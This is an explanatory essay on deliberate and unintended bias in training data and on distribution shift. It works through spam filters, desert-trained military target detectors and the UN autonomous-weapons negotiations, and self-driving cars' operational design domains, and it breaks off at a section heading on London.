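# Deliberate and Unintended Bias in Training Data, and Distribution Shift at Deployment

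## What bias, selection and distribution shift mean

A machine-learning model is a program that makes predictions based on examples. A developer gathers past cases, each pairing an input with its correct answer, and runs a learning algorithm on them. The resulting model predicts answers for new inputs. In an email spam filter, for example, the inputs are messages and the answer for each is "spam" or "not spam". The filter's accuracy depends heavily on which messages the developer had available.

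The training distribution is the mix of cases, and their frequencies, that the training examples come from. The deployment distribution is the mix the model receives in use. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. Some shift nearly always exists, because the world changes after the developer collects the data or because the data never matched the place of use.

Developers also narrow training data on purpose. If an office receives mail only in English, its mail filter would improve little from training on a million Finnish messages. Leaving them out is a deliberate restriction, meaning that the developer limits the data to the conditions in which the model is intended to be used. If the office later opens a branch in Helsinki and starts receiving Finnish mail, the filter has not been trained on anything like it, and a previously harmless gap in the data causes errors. Some people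 would call the gap a bias only after the Helsinki branch opens, while others would have called it one from the start. Both usages are correct because the word has two meanings.

### Two senses of bias

In everyday speech, a biased judge is an unfair one, and "bias" usually has this sense in public arguments about algorithms. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021), a survey for philosophers, mentions face recognition that performs worse on people with darker skin or feminine features, and tools for predicting reoffending that rate people of colour as higher risks than white people. Lawyers have made this idea more precise. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) explains that courts recognise two forms of bias: disparate treatment, where a decision intentionally disadvantages a protected group, and disparate impact, where a rule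 that looks neutral has a discriminatory effect.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use an older and more neutral sense of bias as deviation from a standard. An estimate has a statistical bias if it deviates from the true value in the population. A judgement has a moral bias if it deviates from a moral norm, and a legal bias if it deviates from the law. Fazelpour and Danks later specified that the deviation must be systematic, which excludes errors that fall evenly in all directions, since these are only noise. On this definition, the claim that a model is biased is incomplete unless the speaker names the standard.

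The same fact can be a bias by one standard and not by another. In the US employment figures that Danks and London cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, so both are statistical biases. Whether either is also a moral bias depends on who ought to hold which jobs and on how the differences arose.

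The neutral sense of "bias" is more useful for questions about training data, because it lets an engineer report that a dataset is heavily skewed towards English without conceding that anyone has been wronged. The moral sense is still used, though, and states still disagree over the word when they discuss target recognition for weapons. Emory and Grossman try to connect the two senses by treating all discriminatory bias as a kind of statistical bias, but this works only if the statistical standard is itself just. If the standard is the population as it is, a model that reproduces an existing injustice with perfect accuracy has no statistical bias, even though it is seriously biased in the moral sense.

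### Poor data, or the wrong place

Danks and London name five ways an algorithm can deviate from a standard. Training data bias arises when the data misrepresent the model's intended context. Algorithmic focus bias concerns which information the algorithm uses. If the law forbids a lender to use a variable that predicts default, for example, the lender must choose between a legal bias and a statistical one. Algorithmic processing bias comes from the learning method, and developers often introduce it deliberately. For instance, they may add a smoothing term to stop a model from fitting noise in a small dataset, which makes the estimates more reliable by biasing them statistically. Transfer context bias arises when somebody uses the model outside its intended context. Interpretation bias arises when a person or another program misreads the output.

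Training data bias and transfer context bias are easy to confuse, and both involve a mismatch between data and use. Danks and London illustrate transfer context bias with a healthcare system that is moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic. The patients differ, so its predictions will probably be inaccurate. If it was also designed on the assumption that the clinic has the hospital's resources, it will allocate care badly, and the statistical bias will become a moral one.

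If the English-only spam filter throws out legitimate Finnish mail, the kind of bias depends on where the developer meant it to be used. If the developer built it for English-speaking offices, this is transfer context bias, and the responsibility seems to lie with whoever installed it in Helsinki. If the developer built it for all of Europe, it is training data bias and the developer is at fault. The code, data and errors are identical in both cases. Danks and London acknowledge that the distinction is subtle, and their own example, a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh, could be either kind of bias depending on where the car was supposed to drive.

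Because the classification depends on the developer's intention, it is open to abuse. A developer whose mail filter fails in Finland can claim afterwards that it was only ever meant for English mail, so that the failure is classed as customer misuse instead of poor data. The distinction is therefore useful only if the developer wrote down the intended domain of use before anyone bought the filter.

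### Intention and harm are separate questions

Emory and Grossman describe two identical dice, each weighted to land on six. A gambler uses one to cheat. A school class makes the other because their teacher has promised better marks for rolling more sixes by any method. Both dice are biased intentionally, but only the gambler's bias harms anyone.

The same holds for data. Training a filter on English mail for an English-speaking office is intentional and harmless. If a vendor knows that a fifth of a client's customers write in Polish, but leaves Polish out to save the cost of labelling it, the restriction is just as intentional, and the client loses orders that the filter sends to the junk folder. Harm can also be unintended. Fazelpour and Danks describe a developer who builds a face dataset from pictures of celebrities simply because they are convenient to download. The model will probably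 do worse on groups that are rare among celebrities. Some unintended deviations are harmless. For example, if a disk fault wipes two ordinary weeks from a mail archive, the filter only loses a little data.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories, because a person may intend an act without intending its effect on the data. Amos Storkey gives the example of data cleaning in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues). Someone who collects handwriting samples may discard the illegible ones. If certain characters are illegible more often than others, this unintentionally makes them scarce in the data.

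Danks and London go further and describe a case in which skewed data are the remedy. An algorithm that helps allocate healthcare will affect the future population, so a model that faithfully copies today's pattern may prolong it. For example, if a district has long had too few clinics, the records will show its residents receiving little care, and a model fitted to those records will keep allocating them little. The developer might therefore train on data with the distribution that ought to hold. Those data are biased by a statistical standard, but they are meant to produce a system that is unbiased by the moral standard.

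This argument is weakest in assuming that somebody can say what the right distribution is. Fazelpour and Danks stress that reasonable people disagree about such values, and that even small differences in values lead to different models. In practice, a model of the world as it should be will also mispredict the world as it is, so a hospital that reuses it to forecast next month's demand for beds introduces transfer context bias.

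### Selection in symbols

Write x for an input, y for its correct answer, and p(x, y) for how often each pair occurs in the whole population of cases, say all business email. Let S be a selection variable, equal to 1 if a case entered the training data and 0 if it did not. The training data then come from p(x, y | S = 1), the distribution of cases given that they got in. Bayes' rule connects this to the population:

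p(x, y | S = 1) = p(x, y) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1)

The ratio on the right acts as a weight. Relative to the population, the training data contain too many cases of a given kind if the ratio is above 1, too few if it is between 0 and 1, and none if it is 0.

If the model meets only cases that satisfy the same condition, the deployment distribution is also p(x, y | S = 1), and there is no mismatch, however lopsided the data look beside the population. This is the mathematical defence of deliberate restriction. Problems arise when deployment follows some other distribution, for example the unrestricted p(x, y). How bad they are depends on what drove the selection, which a second line of algebra makes visible:

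p(y | x, S = 1) = p(y | x) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x)

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sort the possibilities by what S depends on. If S depends on neither x nor y, as with the disk fault, nothing shifts. If it depends only on x, the ratio equals 1, so p(y | x) stays the same and only the frequency of the inputs changes. Restricting by language is an example, since the developer picks messages by a property of the text. If S depends on y, the ratio is generally not 1, and the training data misrepresent how inputs relate to answers.

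Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 messages are spam, and that the word "prize" appears in half of the spam and 5% of the legitimate mail. The word then appears in 50 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones, so about 53% of the messages containing it are spam. If a developer balances the dataset by discarding legitimate mail at random until 100 messages of each kind remain, the word appears in 50 spam messages and about 5 legitimate ones. In the balanced dataset, about 91% of the messages containing "prize" are spam.

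Storkey calls this kind of balancing dataset shift "by design". It is common where one answer is rare, as with loan defaults, because examples of the common answer are easy to collect and add little. A developer who knows the discard rate can easily undo the shift. In the example, the odds of spam given "prize" went from 10:9 to 10:1, and multiplying the new odds by one ninth restores the original ones. Many practitioners skip this correction. Storkey observes that they then implicitly treat the balance they picked as the right trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. That may be the trade-off they want, though few will have worked it out.

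Selection on x alone is less harmful, with three qualifications. One is that selection may depend on something related to y that x leaves out. Suppose that a mail server deletes all messages from senders on a blocklist of known spammers before the archive stores them, and that the filter uses only the text as x. Blocked senders mostly send spam, so among messages with the same wording, spam was less likely to reach the archive. S therefore depends on y even given x.

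The support of a distribution is the set of cases that have any chance of appearing in it. A standard way to correct for a change in inputs is to weight each training example's error by how much more common its input is in deployment than in training. *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) states that this works only if the support of the deployment distribution lies inside the support of the training distribution. When a developer deliberately restricts the training data to one domain, using the model outside that domain usually breaks this condition. The English filter's training data contain no Finnish messages, so there are none to weight, and knowing that p(y | x) is unchanged gives the developer no information about Finnish.

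The last qualification is that even if the true p(y | x) stays fixed, a simple model may have learned an approximation that holds only where the training data were dense. Storkey gives the example of fitting a straight line to a curve. A line fitted to the whole curve is poor nearly everywhere. Fitting it to one short stretch makes it good there but useless elsewhere. This is an argument for restriction, because a small model can do well on a small domain. Storkey regards the gain as a saving in computation, which a sufficiently flexible model would not need.

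### From selection bias to three kinds of shift

Economists studied sample selection bias before machine learning researchers did. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, applied his solution to the labour supply of women. A survey records a wage only for a woman who has a job, and a woman who could earn little has less reason to take one, so the recorded wages misrepresent what the others would earn. In the description of his method by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the analyst first models selection using everyone in the survey and computes a score z for how likely each person was to be selected. The analyst then uses z to calculate a correction term, λ = φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. This term is large for people who are in the sample although they were unlikely to be selected. Finally,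 the analyst adds λ to the wage regression as an extra variable to correct for the selection bias. The method assumes linear relations and normally distributed errors, and it has little power if the same variables explain both the selection and the wage.

Machine-learning researchers took up the wider question of any difference between training and use, whatever its cause. The collection that Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues edited grew out of a 2006 workshop and gave the field the name "dataset shift", which means the same as distribution shift. The vocabulary stayed untidy for years. When Moreno-Torres and colleagues surveyed it, they found authors using "covariate shift" in contradictory ways, and they proposed definitions close to these:

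| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The relation between an input and its correct answer | A smoking ban reduces heavy smoking, but the cancer risk for a given habit is as before |
| Label shift | How often each answer occurs | The inputs that go with each answer | Spam rises from 10% to 40% of mail and looks the same as ever |
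| Concept shift | The correct answer for the same input | In the pure case, how often each input occurs | Staff subscribe to a newsletter that they used to report as spam |

Selection on x produces covariate shift when the model is deployed on the full population, and selection on y alone produces label shift (Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it prior probability shift). Concept shift can follow when selection depends on both x and y. It also happens without selection, when the world changes.

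Label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse because p(y | x) changes in both. In the "prize" example, that probability rose from 53% to 91% although no message had changed its label. An analyst has to check p(x | y) to tell the two apart. If spam still looks like the old spam, that indicates label shift.

The table describes pure cases, in which only one term of the equation changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside combinations, such as a change in both the inputs and the relation, because they considered them rarer and, as of 2012, seemingly impossible to solve. But their conclusion concedes that moving a model to another continent can change the data in arbitrary ways, which casts some doubt on the claim that combinations are rarer. A change of place is one of the most common reasons for a shift, and it can change more than one term at once.

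### When a restriction is defensible

Restricting the training data is defensible if the developer states the intended domain of use, the data match that domain, users use the model only within it, and somebody checks that these conditions still hold over time.

For the spam filter, "English mail" is too loose a description. A buyer can compare "English-language business mail to British offices, judged by its text" with their own inbox. The data must then match that description in their proportions as well as their language. A university's archive from ten years ago is in English but would be poor data for a law firm's filter. According to Fazelpour and Danks, the deployment context must be similar to the context in which the data were collected or, failing that, the differences must be known.

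Danks and London recommend keeping a model inside its domain when a system does not match its task. Here, a language detector could deliver any non-English message unfiltered. The staff in Helsinki would then get more spam than their colleagues but keep their legitimate mail. Whether it is fair to offer them the poorer service depends on a moral or legal standard, which a restriction can fail even if it meets all four conditions. A law firm may choose which languages to support, but a public office that filters complaints from residents has less freedom to do so.

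Checking is necessary because spammers adapt to the filter, and because the office and its correspondents change. Official guidance has begun to call for such checks. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 6*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, accepts that some biases are constructive, but requires agencies to identify how bias could affect people, assess its impact and manage it over the system's life. It also warns against relying on averages, because a cancer detector that is 90% accurate overall may do much worse on a minority of patients. The office should count wrongly blocked messages separately for different groups of senders. People who write English as a second language are within the stated domain, but their phrasing may be almost as rare in the training data as Finnish.

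## Target recognition trained on one terrain and used on another

A target-recognition model receives an image from a camera or another sensor and predicts what it shows, such as a tank, a lorry or empty ground. Some of these models advise human analysts. Others are part of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. An army that expects to fight in a desert has good reason to train its model on desert images, just as the English-speaking office had good reason to train its spam filter on English emails. But the army will find it harder than the office to keep its model inside the intended domain, because it may have no images from the place where it will fight, and the fighting may move to different terrain.

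### Why the data rarely match the battlefield

*Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* is a 2018 primer for non-technical readers from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It adopts the neutral sense of bias and the five sources of bias that Danks and London listed in 2017, and applies them to war. Engineers usually develop weapons far from the region where the fighting takes place, and train them on whatever data they can get from a laboratory or field trials. Data that represent the region of fighting may be difficult or even impossible to obtain.

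The mismatch can be hard for a person to notice. According to UNIDIR's primer, a difference in soil composition alone could seriously degrade a system's perception. The primer gives no mechanism, but one possibility is that the model has learned shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not in general. A dark vehicle stands out against pale sand and leaves visible tracks, so a model trained on such pictures may come to rely on the contrast or the tracks. Both cues disappear on dark, stony ground, even though most people would still call the place a desert.

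Opponents make the problem worse. UNIDIR doubts whether a battlefield has a stable context at all, because it is an adversarial environment. If an enemy discovers that a model performs poorly among trees, it can move its vehicles there, which shifts the deployment distribution towards the cases the model gets wrong.

UNIDIR also warns that a weapon that works on open terrain could be quite biased in a densely populated city. If the developers meant it for open terrain, this is transfer context bias. Buildings hide vehicles and change the background, but part of the problem would remain even if every image were as clear as before, because military vehicles may be rarer in the city. Suppose a model flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. On a battlefield where half of the vehicles are military, 95% of the flagged vehicles are military. In a city with 10,000 vehicles,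 of which 100 are military, the model flags 95 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, so only about 16% of the flagged vehicles are military.

The proportions of military and civilian vehicles, which engineers call base rates, may differ between the terrain used for training and the terrain where a weapon is used. This difference is called label shift. UNIDIR notes that a model with too few training samples may have to rely on assumed base rates, and that wrong assumptions can bias a weapon even if its training data are accurate.

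None of these warnings comes with a measurement. UNIDIR's military examples are hypothetical, and the primer notes that people had not yet written much about bias in weapon systems specifically. Six years later, Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the literature for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and consulted experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They still described the humanitarian consequences of bias as relatively underexplored. Their terrain example, a threat-perception tool trained on rural data that may be inaccurate in cities, is also hypothetical.

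Secrecy may be one reason for the lack of figures. According to UNIDIR, most developers treat their training data as proprietary and do not publish them, so users may not discover a bias until it has done considerable harm. A hypothetical case can show how large the effect could be and what a developer could do about it, but not how often it happens.

### A detector that scores 91.5% in one place and 67% in another

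Suppose a detector classifies images by whether they contain a military vehicle, and it is right on 95% of desert images and 60% of forest images. The developer tests it on 900 desert images and 100 forest images. It classifies 855 of the desert images and 60 of the forest images correctly, for an overall accuracy of 91.5%. The army then uses it in a region where 80% of the scenes are forest.

| Terrain | Accuracy | Share of test images | Share of scenes in use |
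|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 95% | 90% | 20% |
| Forest | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | | 91.5% | 67% |

The last figure comes from 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. This is a covariate shift, because the mix of inputs has changed while the detector and its accuracy on each terrain have stayed the same. If f is the share of forest, the accuracy is 0.95 − 0.35f, so every ten percentage points of forest lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. An enemy who moves into the trees raises f, and the same formula gives the resulting drop in accuracy.

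A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish missed vehicles from false alarms. Suppose that 50 of the 100 forest images contain a military vehicle, and the detector scores 60%, making 40 errors. If all 40 are misses, it finds only 10 of the 50 vehicles but never raises a false alarm. If all 40 are false alarms, it finds all 50 vehicles but also reports a vehicle in 40 of the 50 images that have none.

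Blanchard and Bruun point out that a weapon's false alarms, if not corrected by a human, may lead to attacks on civilians and breach the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war that attackers must tell civilians from combatants. A useful test report would therefore give the rates of both false alarms and missed targets for each terrain.

### Correcting the score with weights

The developer can work out the 67% without collecting any new images, provided that somebody knows the mix of terrain in the new region. The method, importance weighting, gives each test image a weight equal to its terrain's share in use divided by its share in the test set:

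w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x)

Each desert image gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, and each forest image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. The 855 correct desert images then count as 190 and the 60 correct forest images as 480. The total is 670 out of 1,000, a weighted accuracy of 67%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because four fifths of it now depends on 100 images. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted images that would give about the same precision:

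n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights in the example add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to about 44 for the desert images and 6,400 for the forest images. Dividing the square of the total weight, 1,000,000, by the sum of the squares, 6,444, gives about 155, so the thousand weighted images carry roughly as much information as 155 images from the new region.

The formula is approximate because it assumes that the detector's answers vary equally on both terrains, but it works well enough here. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is 3.9 percentage points when calculated directly, close to the 3.8 points expected with 155 images from the new region. With 1,000 images from that region, it would be 1.5 points. The developer should therefore report an accuracy of 67%, probably between 59% and 75%. The uncorrected figure of 91.5% looks much more precise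 because its standard error is only 0.9 points, but it is wrong by 24.5 points.

The developer can also use the calculation to decide which images to collect next. Another 300 forest images would reduce the standard error from 3.9 points to 2.0, while another 10,000 desert images would leave it unchanged. An army that already has years of footage from a desert test range may therefore gain more from a week of filming in a forest than from another year of filming at the range.

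Developers can use the same weights in training, so that an error on a forest image is multiplied by 8 and an error on a desert image by 0.22. The learning algorithm then trades some accuracy in the desert for better results in the forest, which helps if the model is too simple to do well in both. A more flexible model may already classify every training image correctly, leaving little error to weight. Weighting adds no new forest images in either case, so it is more useful for estimating how badly a detector will do than for improving it.

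### What the weights cannot repair

If the test set had none of its 100 forest images, the weight for forest would be 0.8 / 0, which is undefined. This breaks the support condition, as Finnish mail did for the spam filter, but here the developer can calculate the range of possible accuracies. The desert scenes contribute 0.2 × 0.95, or 19 points, to the accuracy in the new region, and the forest scenes could contribute anything from 0 to 80 points. The accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 99%, and no number of extra desert images would narrow that range much.

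A few forest images would technically satisfy the condition but help very little. With 5 forest images among the 1,000, each would get a weight of 160, and the effective sample size would be about 8. Synthetic forest images could fill the gap, but the quality of the simulation would then limit the result.

Weighting also assumes that forest and desert look the same in the new region as in the test set. UNIDIR's soil example shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose that the 95% for desert is an average of 97% on pale sand, which covers nine tenths of the desert images, and 77% on dark gravel, which covers the rest. If the desert in the new region is all gravel, the overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.60, or 63.4%, and the developer's 67% is too high. Weights based only on the labels "desert" and "forest" cannot correct for the difference in soil, but weights that included soil type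 could, if it had been recorded.

The developer also needs to know the new mix. UNIDIR says statistical adjustments can reduce the bias if developers know the type and degree of the mismatch, but that they rarely know its full extent. A statistical test on incoming images may show that the terrain has changed, but by then the detector is already in use.

If the accuracy on each terrain is known and stable, no mix of the two can bring the detector's overall accuracy below 60%. For a commander who doesn't know where the next fight will be, that lower limit is probably more useful than an average for an assumed mix. The limit accounts only for changes in the mix, though, and snowfall or a new kind of camouflage could still reduce the accuracy on either terrain below its tested value.

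### Keeping a weapon on its own terrain

If the developer has no forest data, training only on desert data is still defensible, provided the weapon is used only in the desert. UNIDIR makes commanders responsible for knowing which contexts the developers intended a weapon for and how it performs there, and for using it nowhere else.

The primer is not very confident that armed forces will always keep these systems to the conditions they were designed for. Armed forces have a well-documented history of using weapons in places and against targets that the designers did not intend, and UNIDIR expects the risk to grow where command structures are weak. A unit under attack in a forest, with only a system trained on desert terrain, will probably use it.

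Commanders can also misunderstand what a system does. UNIDIR imagines a weapon that fires on ships when they cross a certain line. A commander might believe that it distinguishes enemy ships from friendly ones, but it will fire on friendly ships that cross the line and spare hostile ones that don't. The 91.5% figure could mislead in a similar way, because it sounds like a property of the detector but depends on the mix of test images.

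Buyers have more power to prevent this than commanders do, because they can act before the weapon is deployed. UNIDIR suggests that the purchasing agency set standards for the system, or demand detailed information about the training data and the intended contexts of use. The agency could then adapt the rules of engagement, for example by barring the detector from forests or requiring a person to confirm each target there.

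UNIDIR lists human confirmation among its suggestions but cautions that people have biases too. Blanchard and Bruun are more worried about human confirmation. They describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and note that fast decisions leave less time to catch mistakes. Also, if leaves hide half of the vehicle, the person who checks the image may not see much more than the detector did.

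### The dispute over "unintended" bias

UNIDIR first asks whether a bias does harm. Some biases improve a system's performance, and according to its primer, the only way to remove them all might be to replace the system with a random number generator. Diplomats have had to decide whether an international text on autonomous weapons should also allow for biases that do no harm.

States have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to the treaty's member states, has worked on a draft known as the rolling text. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have states act against "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", but only "as much as possible".

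The word "unintended" reflects an older disagreement. Blanchard and Bruun, citing interventions by the United States, South Korea and Austria in March 2024, report that states have argued over whether bias is wanted or unwanted, and intended or unintended. They attribute this to states lacking a shared idea of what bias is and whether it is always bad.

The two senses of "bias" explain much of the dispute. In the neutral sense, the desert detector is biased towards deserts by design, and a duty to prevent all bias would forbid a sensible design. Limiting the duty to "unintended" bias allows such choices. In the moral sense, though, the qualifier sounds like permission to discriminate on purpose. The US Department of Defense uses the same qualifier in its directive on autonomy in weapons, which includes a commitment to "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities".

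Other states want the text to name the people at risk. Blanchard and Bruun quote a working paper by nine states, among them Austria, Canada, Germany and Mexico, that refers to growing documentation of gender and racial bias in AI and warns that data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities. These states probably want the groups named because a general duty to reduce bias could be met by improving average accuracy, even if the remaining errors fall mostly on one part of the population.

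The positions are closer than this suggests. Argentina, France, Palestine and Sierra Leone are among the states that have warned about "unintentional social biases, including gender and racial bias", a phrase that keeps the qualifier "unintentional" but also names gender and race. The Department of Defense also refers to the "equitable" use of AI. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that states share a concern about fairness. They propose a definition based on this concern, under which bias in military AI means systematically skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour depending on social characteristics such as race, gender and class.

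This definition captures what most of these governments seem to be worried about, but it fits terrain badly. A detector that mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles in every forest, whoever is driving, would not be biased under it. Yet Blanchard and Bruun count the rural tool that fails in cities as an example of bias. They could reply that terrain and population often go together. If a minority lives in the forest and the majority on the plain, a detector that performs poorly in forests will expose the minority to more errors, even if its training data contain no pictures of people. Where the population is the same on both terrains, the failure is a reliability problem, which the definition does not cover.

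"Unintended" has a more serious weakness, because it excludes harmful choices that somebody made deliberately. Most racial bias in a model is unintended, so the December wording would cover it. But Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that use age, gender or race as a stand-in for combatant status. If a developer instructs a system to treat men of a certain age as likely fighters, that bias is intended. A duty to reduce unintended bias would not apply, although other rules of war would, including the principle of distinction.

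The detector trained on desert data is a borderline case, because the developer deliberately restricted the training data but nobody intended the errors in the forest. "Harmful" or "unjustified" would be better criteria than "unintended", but states would then have to agree on which harms count. This may be why a term based on intent is attractive.

Campaigners have focused on making sure the draft mentions bias at all. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, used its statement to the March session, *Box IV* (2026), to ask states to negotiate the draft into a legally binding instrument.

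At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, it went further and argued that the response to algorithmic bias must include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Such a ban would remove the cases in which racism and sexism matter most directly, but it would not help a tractor driver who is attacked because the detector misclassified his vehicle.

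The governments that discussed bias at that session focused mostly on how strong the duty to reduce it should be. The transcripts were produced by speech-recognition software, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the positions are clear. In the United Nations transcript of an afternoon meeting, Ukraine asked to replace "should" with "must", because it regards reducing bias as one of the precautions the law already requires in attack and defence. Peru wanted to replace "as much as possible" with "to the extent feasible", and Panama agreed. Mozambique listed bias in data, bias in AI models and automation bias as separate risks.

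### What the draft would require of a test

The passage on testing matters more for a change of terrain than the one on bias. The December draft called for testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", so that commanders and operators understand what a weapon can and cannot do. The chair told the final session that the group had adjusted the language over time to keep testing in simulations and prevent battlegrounds from becoming testing grounds. He also thought "realistic" was ambiguous and had removed it from his latest proposal.

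Several delegations wanted the requirement for realistic simulations restored. Australia argued that such simulations give users confidence in a system and inform their judgement. Mexico linked the requirement to bias, saying that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom preferred to require simulations only when necessary, since other evidence may be enough to establish how a weapon will perform. Spain would have accepted the words "testing and evaluation" alone.

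Utrecht University, speaking also for a law and security institute from the Asia-Pacific region, came closest to raising the statistical problem. It objected to the chair deleting the word "variable" before "environments", because states could then test a weapon in a narrow range of settings that did not match its actual use. It proposed restoring the word or requiring testing in "representative and anticipated" environments.

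Testing the desert detector in "variable" environments would include some forest, as the support condition requires. A "representative" test would include forest in the right proportion, or enough of it to weight the results correctly. If the test has to cover only "anticipated" environments, an army that anticipates only a desert war could leave the forest out and still comply. That would be acceptable if the army also kept the weapon out of forests, but the testing passage alone does not ensure this.

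Legal review has a similar gap. The draft would have states review an existing weapon again after modifications that significantly affect how it identifies targets or its likely effects. Retraining the detector on forest images would probably trigger such a review. Moving the detector from desert to forest without changing it is not a modification, even though its accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. UNIDIR warned in 2018 that policies focused on performance in one known context reveal little about how a weapon will behave in another.

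A record of where the training data came from would help a commander notice the problem. The delegations discussed this as part of traceability, which the United Kingdom described as the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the lineage of its data and the logic behind its outputs. It nevertheless suggested referring only to explainability, as the clearer term. Russia objected that neither concept had an agreed meaning. When the terrain changes, the origin of the data is more useful to know, because a list of where the images were taken would immediately show that none came from a forest, which an explanation of why the detector flagged a particular shape may not.

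The UN's disarmament office lists a revised draft of 3 September (UNODA, 2026), and the group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, its chair later told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). Delegations were still rewriting the passages on bias and testing that week, so the December wording may not match the final text. In November the convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

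## Self-driving cars outside the area they were trained for

A self-driving car relies on learned models to recognise its surroundings and predict what other road users will do. Unlike an army with a desert-trained detector, the company that runs the car can send drivers to film a new city before carrying passengers there, and can keep the car out of places the company has not prepared for. The industry also has a standard way to document these limits.

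### A car trained only in Pittsburgh

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London imagine a car meant for the whole United States but trained entirely or mostly on data from one city, such as Pittsburgh. The car might learn regional customs instead of patterns that hold across the country. They don't name a custom, but in a well-known Pittsburgh one, drivers going straight often let the first oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light turns green. A car that learned to expect this could cause a crash in a city where drivers don't do it.

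Judged by Pittsburgh's own traffic, the same car may have no statistical bias at all. What changes the verdict is where the company meant it to drive:

| Intended area | Where it drives | Verdict on a car trained only in Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Pittsburgh | No bias from the training data |
| United States | Anywhere in the United States | Training data bias |
| United States | Britain | Transfer context bias, because the car is misused |
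| The whole world | Britain | Arguably training data bias |

Britain is a harder case than another American city. Much of the difference between Pittsburgh and Phoenix is covariate shift. Phoenix has more glare and fewer steep hills, but a car should brake for a pedestrian in both. British traffic keeps left, so the correct answer changes. Given the same picture of an empty two-lane road, the car should take the right-hand lane in Pittsburgh and the left-hand lane in London. This is concept shift, and giving some American examples more weight than others cannot correct it, because all of them show the wrong lane for Britain.

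Flipping every American recording from left to right would put the cars on the correct side of the road for Britain, but it would also reverse the writing on signs and mirror American traffic rules. Most American states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, so cars in the flipped recordings would turn left at red lights, which is illegal in Britain. Telling the model which country it is in would not help if the data contained no British examples, because the support condition would fail.

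The developer may not notice any of this in the area where the car was trained. UNIDIR, which uses a similar example, points out that a car trained in one setting or one kind of light works properly in those conditions, so the bias appears only when people use the car more widely.

### The operational design domain

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its driving system, or one of the system's features, is "specifically designed to function". The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, repeats this definition from the standard's 2018 edition. The conditions can include limits on the environment, area and time of day, and can require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent.

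Standardland's *ODD* illustrates its definition with specific examples. One system drives only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no road construction. Another drives only within a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development, gives the example of a motorway system that works only on dry, divided four-lane roads.

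An international standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, sets out a hierarchy of conditions that a developer can use to describe a car's domain. It applies mainly to cars at levels 3 and 4 of SAE's scale. At level 3, the car drives itself but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4, nobody needs to take over while the car is inside its domain. A level 5 car would have no limits on its domain.

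A domain describes the conditions in which the car should work, which may not match those in its training data. If a developer explicitly lists heavy rain in the domain but has hardly any recordings of it, the car is still poorly prepared for it. A failure in heavy rain would then be the developer's fault, because the domain included it.

A car can leave its domain even when the developer has defined that domain in writing. According to guidance from the University of York, a developer has to show that the car drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The car can hand control to a human driver or reach what engineers call a minimum risk condition, for example by pulling over and stopping. A driverless taxi has only the second option, although a remote worker may be able to advise it.

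A self-driving car can detect some limits of its domain much more easily than others. It can check its position on a map and the time on a clock, and neither check depends on what its models have learned about traffic. To detect roadworks or a flooded lane, it usually has to recognise them through its sensors. If roadworks are rare in its training data, the car may drive badly among them and also fail to detect that it has left its domain.

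### Preparing a car for London

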